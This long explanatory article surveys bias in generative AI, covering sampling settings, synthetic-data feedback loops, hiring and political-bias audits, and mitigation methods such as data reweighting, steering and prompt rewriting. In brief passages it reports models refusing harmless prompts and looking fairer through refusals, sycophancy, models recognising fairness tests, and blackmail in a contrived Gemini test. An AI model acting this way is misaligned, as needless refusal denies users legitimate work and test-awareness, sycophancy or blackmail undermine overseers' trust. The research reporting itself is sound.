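Even after training, a model's settings can make its outputs more or less skewed. For text, the main setting is temperature, T. The program raises each option's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. A temperature of 1 changes nothing. At 0.5, the program squares the probabilities, so 0.70 and 0.30 become 0.49 and 0.09, which rescale to about 84:16. Always choosing the most likely option gives 100:0. A temperature of 2 narrows the gap, giving about 60:40.

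The effects of training and sampling build on each other. If preference training has already moved the split from 70:30 to 86:14, sampling at a temperature of 0.5 takes it to about 98:2. For the product to end at 70:30 after both steps, the eventual majority would have to start as a 36:64 minority in the pretrained model. A developer who wants a particular level of bias would need to know the reward difference and the temperature before choosing the data, and a customer may change the temperature later.

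Image generators have different settings. Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2026), in *How I Met Your Bias*, tested several of them without retraining the models. One is guidance, which makes a picture follow the prompt more closely. At each step the program makes two estimates, one that takes the prompt into account and one that ignores it, and calculates

guided estimate = estimate with prompt + w × (estimate with prompt − estimate without)

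where w is the guidance scale. A higher w exaggerates whatever distinguishes pictures that fit the prompt from pictures in general. If most training pictures of old people show men, male features are part of that difference.

To measure the effect, the team trained small models on data with a known skew. In one dataset, each handwritten digit usually had its own background colour. In another, nearly all the young faces were female and nearly all the old ones male. The outputs were less skewed than the training data with low guidance and few steps, but more skewed with high guidance, so whether such a model amplifies bias depends on the settings used to run it.

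The number of steps also mattered for Stable Diffusion 2.1. The team asked it for "A portrait photo of a lawyer" and varied the number of steps between 6 and 250. As the number of steps increased, the share of men rose from 94.9 to 98.7 per cent, so women went from about one portrait in 20 to one in 77. Roos and colleagues did not estimate the share of female lawyers in the training data, so this result shows that the setting changes the skew, but not that the model's outputs were more skewed than its data.

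They suggest that taking few steps causes early numerical errors, which push some pictures towards rarer outcomes. If so, the many-step result is closest to what the model learned, and the fairer-looking few-step result is partly a product of error. In one standard type of sampler, however, changing the number of steps did not amplify the bias in the face data.

### When models learn from other models

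When developers train a model on text generated by another model, skew from sampling can enter the new model's training data. Suppose a model with a 70:30 split generates a training set at a temperature of 0.9, and its successor copies the proportions exactly. The split becomes 72:28. After five rounds it is 81:19, although no single round changed it much.

Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, ran five such rounds with a small language model. They first trained it on 27,752 human-written biographies covering 28 professions. In one version, the model received the first 30 tokens of each biography and wrote the rest, so machine-written text made up about half the average biography. In another, it saw three real biographies as examples and wrote a new one. They trained the model on the results, then had the updated model write a new set for the next round.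 In a milder variant, each round of training restarted from an earlier model, but the latest model still wrote the text.

After every round, the model read real biographies and chose between the correct profession and a related one, such as nurse and physician. The team compared how often the model was right for men and for women, and combined the differences across professions into one gap score. The team also tested the model on MMLU, a general knowledge test on which guessing earns about 25 per cent.

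| Round | Continued biographies: gap | MMLU | New biographies: gap | MMLU | Milder variant, continued biographies: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (human text only) | 13.2 | 42.1 | 13.2 | 42.1 | 13.2 |
| 1 | 15.8 | 42.0 | 16.4 | 40.6 | 17.5 |
| 2 | 15.4 | 39.5 | 18.8 | 38.8 | 17.4 |
| 3 | 15.9 | 35.5 | 15.6 | 29.2 | 14.2 |
| 4 | 20.4 | 33.8 | 13.9 | 26.9 | 18.3 |
| 5 | 19.4 | 32.1 | 13.5 | 24.6 | 17.9 |

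Proskurina and colleagues conclude that bias grows before other signs of damage appear. The first round supports this, since the gap rose in every version while MMLU scores hardly moved in two of them. Later rounds fit less well. With continued biographies, the model had lost ten points on MMLU by the end, a serious decline. With new biographies, the gap peaked in round 2 and then fell almost to where it started. By then the model's MMLU score was at chance level and it was worse at identifying professions, so the smaller gap may reflect lost ability more than greater fairness.

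Training on human text had also widened the gap, from 10.3 in the original model to 13.2, before any synthetic text was used. Commercial developers don't usually train a model on its own unfiltered output alone. Earlier research cited by Proskurina and colleagues found that keeping enough human text in the training data can prevent or reduce the general loss of quality. It is unclear whether this also works for bias in large models. Biderman and colleagues also raise the possibility that a bias remains in synthetic text but is harder to detect there.

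Bias can also pass between models after their training has ended. In *Investigating Associational Biases in Inter-Model Communication of Large Generative Models*, Dogan, Weiss and colleagues (2026) used one model to describe photographs of people and Stable Diffusion 3.5 to make a new picture from each description. Among pictures of people dancing or making music, the share of women rose from 23 to 66 per cent and that of younger people from 33 to 86 per cent. In a collection of happy faces, the share of Asian people fell from 16 per cent to less than 1 per cent.

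The descriptions seldom mentioned gender, age or ethnicity. They used "a person", so the image generator filled in the missing details with its defaults, which replaced the variety in the original photographs. These defaults did not always match a stereotype, since pictures of sport also shifted towards women. People had labelled the original photographs, while a model labelled the new ones, so different labelling may explain part of the change.

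People can also carry a model's bias back into training data. Marin-Llobet and colleagues describe hiring experiments in which participants working with a moderately biased system copied its racial preferences almost exactly, and resisted only when the bias was extreme. If such decisions enter later training data, the next model learns from them. That step is plausible, but the experiments did not test it.

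### Hidden instructions and retrieved text

The product built around a model can change the skew in its outputs without changing the model or its sampling settings. Hammad and Sowah noticed that OpenAI altered their prompts before DALL-E 3 received them, and they suggest this may be why its pictures favoured women. They counted pictures from the whole product, so we can't tell from their results what DALL-E 3 would have drawn from the original prompts. Instructions can also distort text, as Wang and colleagues found when they told models to be unbiased.

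Retrieval adds another source of skew, because the model bases its answer on the passages it is given. In a search for arguments about rent control, the software might return eight articles against it and two in favour. A faithful summary of those ten would lean against rent control even if the model had no slant. The imbalance could come from the wording of the query, the way the software ranks results or the collection itself. The transcripts behind Bajour's tool, for example, record what members of parliament chose to discuss, so its answers will leave out residents whose concerns never reached the chamber.

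### Why the stages are hard to separate

The stages interact, so it is hard to say how much of a product's bias comes from each. In the running example, sampling at a temperature of 0.5 raises the first option from 70 to 84 per cent. If preference training had favoured the second option and moved the split to 46:54, the same temperature would lower the first option from 46 to 42 per cent. Sampling at this temperature enlarges whichever lead already exists, so its contribution to bias is not fixed.

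The individual effects are also unknown in a real model. Biderman and colleagues note that each stage of training could amplify, preserve or dampen a bias, and that no studies quantitatively connect data to outputs across the whole process. Elle found dialect gaps at every stage examined, from the splitting of text to the final answers, but trained no models and so could not identify where the gaps entered them. A gap that appears at four stages may have a separate cause at each, or a single early cause that affects every later measurement.

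Marin-Llobet and colleagues want developers to give bias researchers copies of a model saved at successive stages of training. Researchers could run the same test on each copy, much as Xu and colleagues did with Apertus's refusals, to see when a skew appeared or grew. To find out which data caused it, they would still have to retrain the model with different data or estimate the influence of particular training examples.

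## How bias is measured

Before anyone can trace a skew to a stage of training, they need a test that detects it. Researchers mainly use four kinds.

| Test | What the tester does | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Question set | Asks questions for which one answer would be a stereotype | Whether the model gives that answer when asked |
| Paired prompts | Sends the same request twice, changing only a name, a dialect or a political side | Whether the changed detail affects the output |
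| Count | Generates many pictures or stories and counts who appears | The model's default portrayal, compared with a chosen baseline |
| Product audit | Tests or samples the finished service | What users receive, but not which part of the system caused it |

### Questions with a stereotyped answer

To take an invented example, a question set might describe a woman and a man leaving a garage after asking about an engine fault, then ask which of them didn't understand the mechanic. The correct answer is that nobody can tell from the text. A model scores as biased if it names the woman more often than the man over hundreds of such questions.

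These sets are cheap to run, and anyone can rerun them on a new model. But according to *FairFund-Bench* (2026), the best-known ones, such as BBQ and StereoSet, tend to measure stereotyped attitudes. The paper instead tests how models divide charitable aid. A model's answer about the garage reveals little about whom it would shortlist for a job. Marin-Llobet and colleagues argue that a model can pass such a test and still make biased decisions. A bad score is therefore stronger evidence of bias than a good score is of fairness.

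### One résumé under two names

Paired prompts test something closer to a real decision. Economists developed the method to study human employers, sending them identical applications under different names. In an invented example, a tester gives a model each of 1,000 résumés twice, once under a name common among White Americans and once under a name common among Black Americans, and asks each time whether to invite the applicant to an interview.

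| Decision | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Both versions selected | 480 |
| Neither version selected | 460 |
| Only the version with the White name selected | 40 |
| Only the version with the Black name selected | 20 |

The selection rates are 52 and 50 per cent, a gap of 2 percentage points. Only the 60 split pairs contribute to that gap. If the name made no difference, each split pair would be equally likely to favour either name, like a coin toss. Sixty tosses produce a split of 40 to 20 or more uneven between 1 and 2 per cent of the time, so chance is an unlikely explanation. With 200 pairs in total and the same proportions, the split would be 8 to 4, and 12 tosses produce a split at least that uneven 39 per cent of the time. The gap would still be 2 points, but it would not be good evidence that the name made a difference.

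Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, use a standard formula for this comparison, McNemar's test:

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

Here b and c are the numbers of pairs split in each direction. When χ² is above 3.84, a difference that large would occur by chance alone less than 5 per cent of the time. χ² is 6.02 for the 1,000 pairs and 0.75 for the 200 pairs.

A rough formula for the number of pairs a tester needs is

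n ≈ 7.84 × (d − g²) / g²

where g is the gap and d is the share of pairs with split decisions. The constant 7.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting the gap at the 5 per cent threshold. In the invented example d is 0.06, so n is about 1,170. The number depends heavily on how often the model splits a pair, which varied widely among the models that Gao and colleagues tested.

| Model | Split pairs | Gap to detect | Pairs needed |
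|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 2.3% | 2 points | 440 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 5.8% | 2 points | 1,130 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.2% | 2 points | 2,960 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 5.8% | 0.5 points | 18,200 |

Without pairing, tests need larger samples. GPT-3.5-turbo selected about 91 per cent of applicants, and at that rate a tester would need some 3,200 unrelated people in each group to detect a 2-percentage-point gap.

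### What recent hiring audits found

Gao and colleagues tested 14 models released between May 2023 and April 2026, using 24,024 pairs per model built around 6,006 real US job advertisements. The oldest, GPT-3.5-turbo, selected applicants with White names 2.12 points more often. None of the later models significantly favoured White names. Nine favoured Black names, by 0.37 to 3.01 points, though two of those results are no longer significant after correcting for the number of models tested. The other four showed no clear gap. On gender, GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while ten of the twelve later models favoured women, by up to 5.8 points.

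The team reads this as a reversal between generations and suspects that changes in post-training caused it. That is plausible, but the panel has only one model from 2023, GPT-3.5-turbo, to represent the earlier generation. The newest OpenAI model in the panel, GPT-5.4-mini, had no clear gap on race or gender.

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, found even less. In 40,726 requests, they asked five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, to judge job applicants, borrowers and emergency patients by rating, by a yes-or-no decision and by ranking. None of the 36 planned comparisons was statistically significant after the study corrected for the roughly two false alarms that 36 tests at the 5 per cent threshold would produce by chance. Applicants with Black names got slightly higher ratings, by 0.047 on a scale from 1 to 5, the same direction as in most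 of the later models that Gao and colleagues tested. In hiring, the audit could rule out a ranking penalty as large as the biggest one reported for charitable aid, but it could not do so in lending or triage.

More realistic prompts can bring out larger gaps. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) describes tests that added company names, text about company culture and instructions such as "accept only the top 10 per cent of candidates" to hiring prompts. Interview rates differed by up to 12 per cent between groups, favouring Black and female candidates, in models including GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet.

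Salary estimates, by contrast, favoured men. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés and gave them to five mostly older models, each assigned two roles, an ordinary recruiter and a senior expert. In all ten combinations of model and role, the male versions got higher estimates, by 0.98 to 2.82 per cent. But the descriptions of the candidates also differed. A woman might be "understanding" and a man "technical", as women and men are often described. When the team gave the male and female versions of 300 résumés the same descriptions, a male name, title and pronouns raised the estimate in three of four models in the ordinary recruiter role and one of four in the senior expert role. Where that effect was detectable, it accounted for between a third and three fifths of the gap, and the descriptions accounted for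 the rest.

Names are an imperfect signal of race because they also suggest social class. *AgentFairBench* (2026), the source of the profiles that Vohra and Ravikiran used, warns that a Hispanic name does not isolate race. Comparing two names also hides any effect of having a name at all. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) included résumés without names. Compared with those, adding any of the names tested lowered one Gemini model's scores for a weak candidate and raised one Claude model's scores for well-qualified candidates.

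### Dialect as a hidden cue

Dialect is a less obvious hint about an applicant's group than a name. Hofmann and colleagues (2024), whose study of dialect prejudice Resnik cites, gave models the same content in Standard American English and African American English. Several models were more likely to give speakers of African American English lower-status jobs, convict them of a crime and sentence them to death. The models gave favourable answers to direct questions, and *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) notes that this contrast was especially strong in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the newer models of the time.

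Those models are now several generations old. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and Pooja C., 2026) measured which stereotyped traits models associated with tweets that had the same intent in the two dialects. The bias grew when the models received both tweets together and when a label named the dialect. In the 2024 results, however, naming the group had produced more favourable answers. Naming a dialect is not quite the same as naming a race, which may explain the difference.

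Marin-Llobet and colleagues argue that covert bias has continued to grow as models get larger. The résumé audits do not refute this, because a model could learn to treat names equally and still react to dialect. Deleting names from résumés may not help much either. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites a study of nine open-weight models in which the prose of résumés still revealed applicants' identities after the names were removed.

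### Counting people in pictures

Testers mostly measure bias in images by counting the kinds of people shown. In *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Balestri (2026) gave Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 four prompts, "a person", "someone" and two similar phrases, and ran each prompt 400 times on each model. More than 96 per cent of each model's pictures showed white people. Gemini's pictures leaned towards women and the OpenAI model's towards men, so pooling all 3,200 pictures would have partly hidden both skews.

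Counts from small samples are unreliable. *Exposing Blindspots* (2025) reports that doctors were mostly male and nurses mostly female, based on ten pictures per occupation from each model. A model that drew men and women equally often would still produce a split of 8 to 2 or worse in about 11 per cent of sets of ten. With 400 pictures, the margin of error is about five percentage points. Testers can also count people in text, as *Generating the Modal Worker* (2025) does with descriptions of workers in 41 occupations.

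A count records who appears but not how the model portrays them. *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (Alvero, Varuvel Dennison and colleagues, 2026) used software to score the attractiveness of 51,300 faces that 27 image generators produced from prompts that never mentioned looks. The two main scoring programs rated White faces above Black ones in every generator. Such programs may be biased, so the study also ran them on photographs of real people. One program found a White–Black gap of 0.23 standard deviations in the photographs and 0.61 in the generated faces, and the other found 0.38 and 0.74. Bias in the programs could explain gaps in both sets, but it does not easily explain why the gaps were so much larger in the generated faces.

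The same study shows how much the choice of measure matters. When software rated attractiveness, the advantage of Midjourney's faces over photographs fell from 0.88 standard deviations in version 6 to 0.36 in version 8. When 550 people rated a smaller sample, the advantage rose from 0.97 to 1.62 points on a seven-point scale.

### Political slant

Developers also test their own models for political slant, and OpenAI and Anthropic have published their methods. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 questions on 100 topics, with each topic phrased in five ways, from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. Another model, GPT-5 thinking, grades the answers from 0 to 1 for five faults:

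- dismissing the user's view
- amplifying the user's slant
- stating political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more than the other
- refusing without a good reason

The older models GPT-4o and o3 had worst-case bias scores of 0.107 and 0.138, and OpenAI reported that the GPT-5 models reduced bias by about 30 per cent. Charged liberal questions biased answers more than charged conservative ones did. The scores are hard to interpret in absolute terms because even the answers OpenAI wrote as examples of objectivity did not score zero.

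Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses paired prompts, such as requests for persuasive essays on opposite sides of a healthcare dispute. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded 1,350 pairs for whether both sides got equally helpful answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 per cent, Grok 4 scored 96, Anthropic's own two models 95 and 94, GPT-5 89 and Llama 4 66. Both companies therefore used one of the models under test as the grader. Anthropic checked its grader against GPT-5, whose grades matched on 92 per cent of pairs. Human graders on a similar task agreed with each other 85 per cent of the time.

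Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, dispute that such scores capture the important kind of bias. The team, mostly from the Center for AI Safety, wrote prompts on 50 pairs of subjects, such as gun control and Second Amendment rights, and graded whether the rhetoric in the responses was symmetrical. GPT-5.5 wrote a long critique when asked to attack Christianity, but when asked to attack Islam, it declined to make a blanket attack and criticized specific practices with several qualifications. The team also ran Anthropic's test on newer models.

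| Company | Anthropic's result (2025) | Same test, newer model (2026) | Newer model's rhetorical symmetry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.1: 95% | Claude Opus 4.7: 90% | 39.3% |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 97% | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 91% | 40.5% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5: 89% | GPT-5.5: 90% | 38.0% |
| xAI | Grok 4: 96% | Grok 4.3: 53% | 25.2% |

Grok's fall doesn't necessarily mean that the model became less fair, because the grader and other settings also changed. A separate problem is that the symmetry score assumes the two subjects in each pair deserve the same treatment, though the pairs include Bernie Sanders with Donald Trump, and empathy with logic. An accurate writer would treat two subjects differently where the evidence about them differs.

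Other outsiders measure models' political positions rather than how evenly they help. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026) lists several studies that place most models left of centre, including one with 2,500 political statements, but criticises the use of questionnaires designed for people. In research described by the Stanford Graduate School of Business, users also overwhelmingly perceived a left-leaning slant in some of the most popular models. There is also disagreement about what counts as unbiased. The Decoder's *Anthropic steers Claude to acknowledge conservative positions* argues that Anthropic is adapting Claude to current political demands in the United States. Anthropic itself says there is no agreed definition of political bias.

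### The same question in another language

Both companies focused on US politics, and OpenAI began with questions in English. Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models in 16 languages on 14 topics in *Clash of Languages*. For each combination, they asked the model for ten texts in favour of a position, ten against it and ten neutral ones. Software then placed the neutral texts on a scale between the model's texts for the position and its texts against it.

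Language accounted for 62 per cent of the systematic variation in where the neutral texts fell, the topic for 26 per cent and the choice of model for 12 per cent. No language leaned consistently one way, so a developer can't apply one correction per language. Part of the language effect may come from translation, since swapping near-synonyms within one language also moved the neutral point, by 0.163 on the study's scale. Changing the language moved it by 0.284, and changing the model by 0.085.

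The team also used Anthropic's paired method on 12,318 pairs of texts and found that 14.5 per cent were uneven. All 11 models did worst on gender, immigration and climate change, where only 60 to 75 per cent of pairs were even.

### Why scores disagree

Amayuelas and colleagues found that prompt wording affected results more than language, topic and model combined. Differences among texts written for the same model, language and topic accounted for 88 per cent of the variation, and this share hardly changed when the team removed sampling randomness. A test with one prompt per topic may therefore mostly measure the effect of that prompt's wording.

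Wording seems to matter less when the answer is a number. In Vohra and Ravikiran's hiring test, rewording the instructions had almost no effect on the ratings of Black-named applicants when the comparison used the same applications. It had first appeared to lower their ratings by 0.32 points, but the two groups had been given different applications by mistake. The order of candidates had a larger effect. Being listed first improved a candidate's rank by 0.11 places, about twice the largest demographic effect on ranking, although the data could not firmly establish which effect was larger.

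Graders also apply the same instructions differently. When three models graded the texts that Amayuelas and colleagues collected, the share of pairs they rated as even ranged from 85.9 to 97.2 per cent, depending on the model. All three agreed on which topics were worst, so the ranking of topics is more trustworthy than the overall percentage.

Refusals and vague answers can make a model look fairer than it is. In *Poli-Bias* (2026), a test about international conflicts, refusing a request about one country counts as unequal treatment, but refusing it about both does not. Under such a rule, a model that refused everything would look perfectly fair. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5, as a grader, sometimes passed pairs in which an answer merely acknowledged that the issue was complex, while Claude failed them. This difference was greatest for Llama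 4's answers. Anthropic reports refusals separately, and Phan and colleagues score helpfulness separately, which makes this kind of false fairness visible.

A model may also recognise that it is being tested. When Vohra and Ravikiran showed models one profile under four names, the models ranked all four equally every time. When asked afterwards what the request was for, they mentioned a fairness or bias test unprompted in 89 per cent of cases. But they also gave equal rankings to every set of profiles that differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, so the equal rankings do not prove that they were hiding a preference. With profiles of varying quality, only 2 per cent of the answers mentioned a fairness test. When given a list of possible purposes, the models chose a fairness test for 70 per cent of these sets, and for 74 per cent of sets with no demographic contrast. Estimates of how often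 models recognise a test therefore depend on how the researcher asks.

### From test scores to use

Even a consistent score may not predict what users get. Maghool and Ceravolo (2026), in *The Gold in Bias*, use the term external validity for the degree to which a result holds outside the test. Auditing the whole product, including its system prompt, filters and retrieval, improves external validity because these components can change the output. When Phan and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.7 the public system prompt from Anthropic's web service, its rhetorical symmetry rose from 39.3 to 50.8 per cent, while its helpfulness score fell from 64.3 to 52.4.

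Real traffic shows how people use a model, but usually only the company can see it. OpenAI applied its grading method to a sample of ChatGPT's traffic and estimated that less than 0.01 per cent of responses showed signs of political bias. That is a share of all responses, including recipes and code, so the rate among political responses could be higher. If one response in 1,000 were about politics, 0.01 per cent of all responses would equal a tenth of the political ones. OpenAI also left out behaviour tied to web search.

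New York City requires audits of hiring software, and these audits can compare selection rates among real applicants. Because those applicants differ in experience as well as in race and gender, a gap in selection rates does not by itself show that the software reacted to race or gender. A paired test avoids this problem by comparing applications that differ only in the trait being tested, but it uses constructed applications instead of real applicants, and often a substitute for the real product.

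Few studies measure how skewed AI output affects people. In an experiment by Alvero and colleagues, 570 US adults judged applicants for a customer service job. Those who first saw applicants with AI-generated faces then rated an identical set of real candidates as less trustworthy and less hireable, and recommended fewer of them for interviews. Retouched photographs had no such effect. The team chose generated faces that people found especially attractive, so everyday exposure to AI-generated faces may have a weaker effect.

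## How developers try to reduce bias

Developers who find bias in testing can act at any stage from collecting the data to showing the user the result. Changing the data can affect everything the model then learns, but developers have to train a model again to test the change. They can also change the product, which takes effect immediately but leaves the model unchanged.

### Rebalancing and filtering the data

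Filters that developers use for other purposes can skew a model's output. In 2022, OpenAI described removing violent and sexual pictures from the hundreds of millions of captioned images it had collected for DALL-E 2. To check the filters, the company trained two copies of an earlier image model, GLIDE, one on all the data and one on the filtered data. For the prompt "a ceo", the model trained on all the data drew more men than women, while the one trained on filtered data drew almost only men. OpenAI suspected that the collection showed women in sexualised contexts more often than men, and that the filters themselves might be biased.

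OpenAI used the captions to measure the effect of filtering. The word "woman" had become 14 per cent less frequent and "man" 6 per cent less frequent. If the two words had been equally common before filtering, "woman" would now make up about 48 per cent of their combined total. That is a small change, so either the filters removed far more women from pictures of executives in particular, or the model enlarged the difference.

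OpenAI's remedy was to give some of the remaining pictures more weight in training. Suppose a collection is half cats and half dogs, and a filter removes 50 per cent of the cats and 75 per cent of the dogs. Cats now outnumber dogs two to one, and doubling the training penalty for every dog picture restores the balance. To do this without listing every category by hand, OpenAI trained a classifier to guess whether a picture came from the unfiltered or the filtered collection, and calculated

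weight = P(unfiltered | image) / P(filtered | image)

If the classifier gives a picture an 80 per cent chance of coming from the unfiltered collection, the picture gets a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4. OpenAI kept the classifier weak so that it would learn broad kinds of picture instead of the filter's exact rules.

After reweighting, the frequencies of "man" and "woman" were within about 1 per cent of their original values, and GLIDE's pictures were much closer to those of the unfiltered model. But the unfiltered model also drew mostly men as chief executives. OpenAI was trying only to undo the damage done by its filters, and called the bias in the original data a separate and difficult problem. The filters also removed about 5 per cent of the dataset, mostly pictures that broke no rule. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card*, the company loosened its broad filters for the next version and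 added narrower ones, partly to reduce the bias against generating women.

Developers can also filter the example answers they use in post-training. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026), from Google DeepMind, reports that this often works surprisingly poorly. It studied unwanted traits in a version of Gemini, including confusion about the date and blackmail in a contrived test. For some small sets of prompts, replacing the answers with another model's answers removed the trait, but deleting the prompts and answers did not. One possible explanation is that very mild examples of a trait get past the filter. Date confusion and blackmail are not social biases, but if stereotypes spread in the same way, deleting the visibly stereotyped answers would leave some of the cause in the data.

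### Further training on chosen examples

Developers can add good training examples instead of removing bad ones. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) automates this for several faults, including political bias. The system starts from one bad answer and generates hypotheses about which kinds of request produce the fault. For each hypothesis, it writes 20 requests that should trigger the fault and 20 harmless counterparts. It then trains the model on suitable answers to both, mixed with ordinary examples to preserve its other abilities, and repeats the training with different settings and data proportions.

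The system trained the model to present opposing views on political questions without taking a side. It also trained the model to answer factual or apolitical questions without hedging. A model trained only on disputes might overcorrect and learn to give two sides to a question that has one answer.

The fix raised the score of a small model, Qwen-2.5-7B Instruct, from 45.7 to 70.4 per cent on a test of political neutrality written by other researchers, still about 30 points short of a perfect score. The model lost only half a percentage point on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, and 0.3 points on a science test, both well within the margin of error.

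Settings chosen for one model can badly damage another. When Zhang and colleagues used Qwen's settings on Llama-3.1-8B with a simpler mix of examples, its MMLU-Pro score fell from 46 to 12 per cent. To prevent this, their system used ordinary examples for 85 per cent of the training mix. That left only 15 per cent for correcting sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with a user's mistakes, so the improvement was small. An existing dataset meant to reduce sycophancy even made Qwen more sycophantic.

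### Rewarding less stereotyped answers

Preference training can work against stereotypes if the judge gives higher scores to answers that avoid them. The difficulty is setting the size of the reward. Suppose, as an invented example, that the reward multiplies the odds of the less stereotyped option by 2.33, which is enough to turn a 70:30 split into an even one. The same reward has different effects elsewhere:

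| Situation | Stereotyped : other, before | After |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's test case | 70:30 | 50:50 |
| A job with a stronger stereotype | 90:10 | 79:21 |
| A job with a weaker stereotype | 55:45 | 34:66 |
| The user has said that the nurse is a woman | 99:1 | 97.7:2.3 |

The correction is too weak in the second row and reverses the skew in the third. In the last row, "she" is the right word, and the reward more than doubles the error rate. A good judge reads the whole request and would not reward "he" there, so real training can do better than a fixed bonus, but only if the judge can tell when "she" is correct in every kind of request the model will meet.

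Hiring audits may show the same pattern. If Gao and colleagues are right that post-training caused the shift from favouring White names to favouring Black ones, developers removed one bias and, in several models, introduced the opposite one.

Preference training can also make a model less useful, as the jump in the smaller Apertus model's refusals showed. But the training stages behind that jump had much wider aims than removing stereotypes, so it doesn't show that reducing bias made the model refuse more.

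### Editing the model's internal representations

A model converts each piece of text into long lists of numbers, called internal representations, and calculates its output from them. Researchers can look for a pattern in these numbers that tracks gender or race. For example, they give the model many pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's gender and average the numbers for each group. The difference between the two averages is a direction, and each text has a position along it.

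Suppose applications from men average +3 along this direction and those from women average −1. A program can set the value to +1, the midpoint, for every applicant while the model is running. Later calculations then use the rest of the application without that signal. This edit does not change the model's parameters, and the program can switch it off for another task.

*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), whose realistic hiring prompts produced gaps of up to 12 per cent, tested a method of this kind on open models. The method reduced the gaps in interview rates to less than 1 per cent in most cases and less than 2.5 per cent in all, while largely preserving the models' performance. The researchers found the directions using simple artificial texts, but the method also worked on the realistic prompts.

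The method needs access to the model's internal numbers, so a customer of an online service cannot apply it. It suits hiring, where an employer wants the model to ignore gender altogether, better than many other uses. A doctor asking about drug doses, for example, may need the model to consider gender. Information about a group may also lie along more than one direction in the model's internal numbers, in which case the edit leaves some of it in place.

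### DALL-E 2 and the hidden words

Developers can try to reduce bias by rewriting the user's request, which requires no training or access to the model's parameters. OpenAI tried this in 2022. It had opened DALL-E 2 to a limited group of users that April, and the company's own examples showed only men for "a builder" and only women for "a flight attendant", according to NBC News' *No quick fix*.

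In July, OpenAI announced a technique for requests such as "firefighter", which describe a person without specifying race or gender. It said only that the technique worked "at the system level". In an internal evaluation, users were 12 times more likely after the change to say that the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds. The company did not publish the two rates behind that ratio. The old rate can have been at most about 8 per cent, since the new one cannot exceed 100 per cent, and both may have been much lower. A rise from 1 per cent to 12 per cent, for example, would give the same ratio.

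On the day of the announcement, Max Woolf, a data scientist at BuzzFeed, reported that the updated product followed prompts less accurately. Other users confirmed this and suspected that the software was adding words to their requests. New Scientist's *AI art tool DALL-E 2 adds 'black' or 'female' to some image prompts* (2022) reports that Richard Zhang of Adobe Research entered the unfinished prompt "a person holding a sign that says" and got a Black woman holding a sign that said "BLACK". A request for a pixel-art stick figure in front of a sign produced a man with the caption "BLACK MALE". Image models of the time seldom drew readable words that were not in the prompt, so these words probably came from hidden additions.

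An OpenAI spokesperson confirmed to New Scientist that the product added a race and gender to "underspecified" prompts, "with weights based on the world's population". OpenAI declined to give the magazine access so it could run its own tests.

The remedy gave users more varied pictures but left the model's associations unchanged, so they would still appear in pictures from any request that bypassed the added words. Sandra Wachter of the University of Oxford called it "a sticking plaster". Woolf thought a real repair would require retraining the whole model. OpenAI had also chosen a baseline for its users. With weights based on the world's population, a user in Oslo and a user in Nairobi would get the same mix of firefighters, whatever the fire services in those cities look like. Because the company hid the change, a user whose sign came out wrong had no way of knowing why.

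### Gemini and the historical figures

Google ran into the opposite problem a year and a half later. At the start of February 2024, it added pictures of people to its Gemini chatbot, using the Imagen 2 image model. Gizmodo (2024) reported that users were soon sharing pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and that many complained the product appeared to refuse to draw white people. Critics including Elon Musk called the company "woke". *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge* (Morris, 2024) reports that Google had paused the feature by 22 February.

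The next day, Raghavan (2024), a Google senior vice president, gave two causes in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. First, Google had tuned the product to show a range of people, because someone who asks for football players or a person walking a dog may well want one, but the tuning did not account for requests where a range is clearly wrong. Second, the model had become far more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless prompts. Raghavan denied that Google had intended to exclude any group and said that a prompt for "a white veterinarian with a dog" should produce exactly that. He did not say whether the tuning had changed the model's parameters, its hidden instructions or both. Google promised to test the feature extensively before switching it back on, but did not guarantee that it would produce no more embarrassing pictures.

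Neither of the two simplest rules works for every request:

| Request | Leave the request alone | Always add variety |
|---|---|---|
| "A firefighter" | Repeats the model's default | Shows a range of people |
| "A white veterinarian with a dog" | Follows the request | May contradict the request |
| "A German soldier in 1943" | Can match the history | Can produce the pictures that embarrassed Google |
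| "A London street in 1900" | Depends on the training pictures | May show the population of the wrong time and place |

OpenAI's rule was more careful than the one in the last column because it applied only when the user had not specified race or gender. This protects the veterinarian prompt but not the soldier prompt, since "a German soldier in 1943", like "a firefighter", doesn't mention race or gender. Telling the two apart requires knowledge of history. The street scene also needs a range of people, but a different range from the world's population today.

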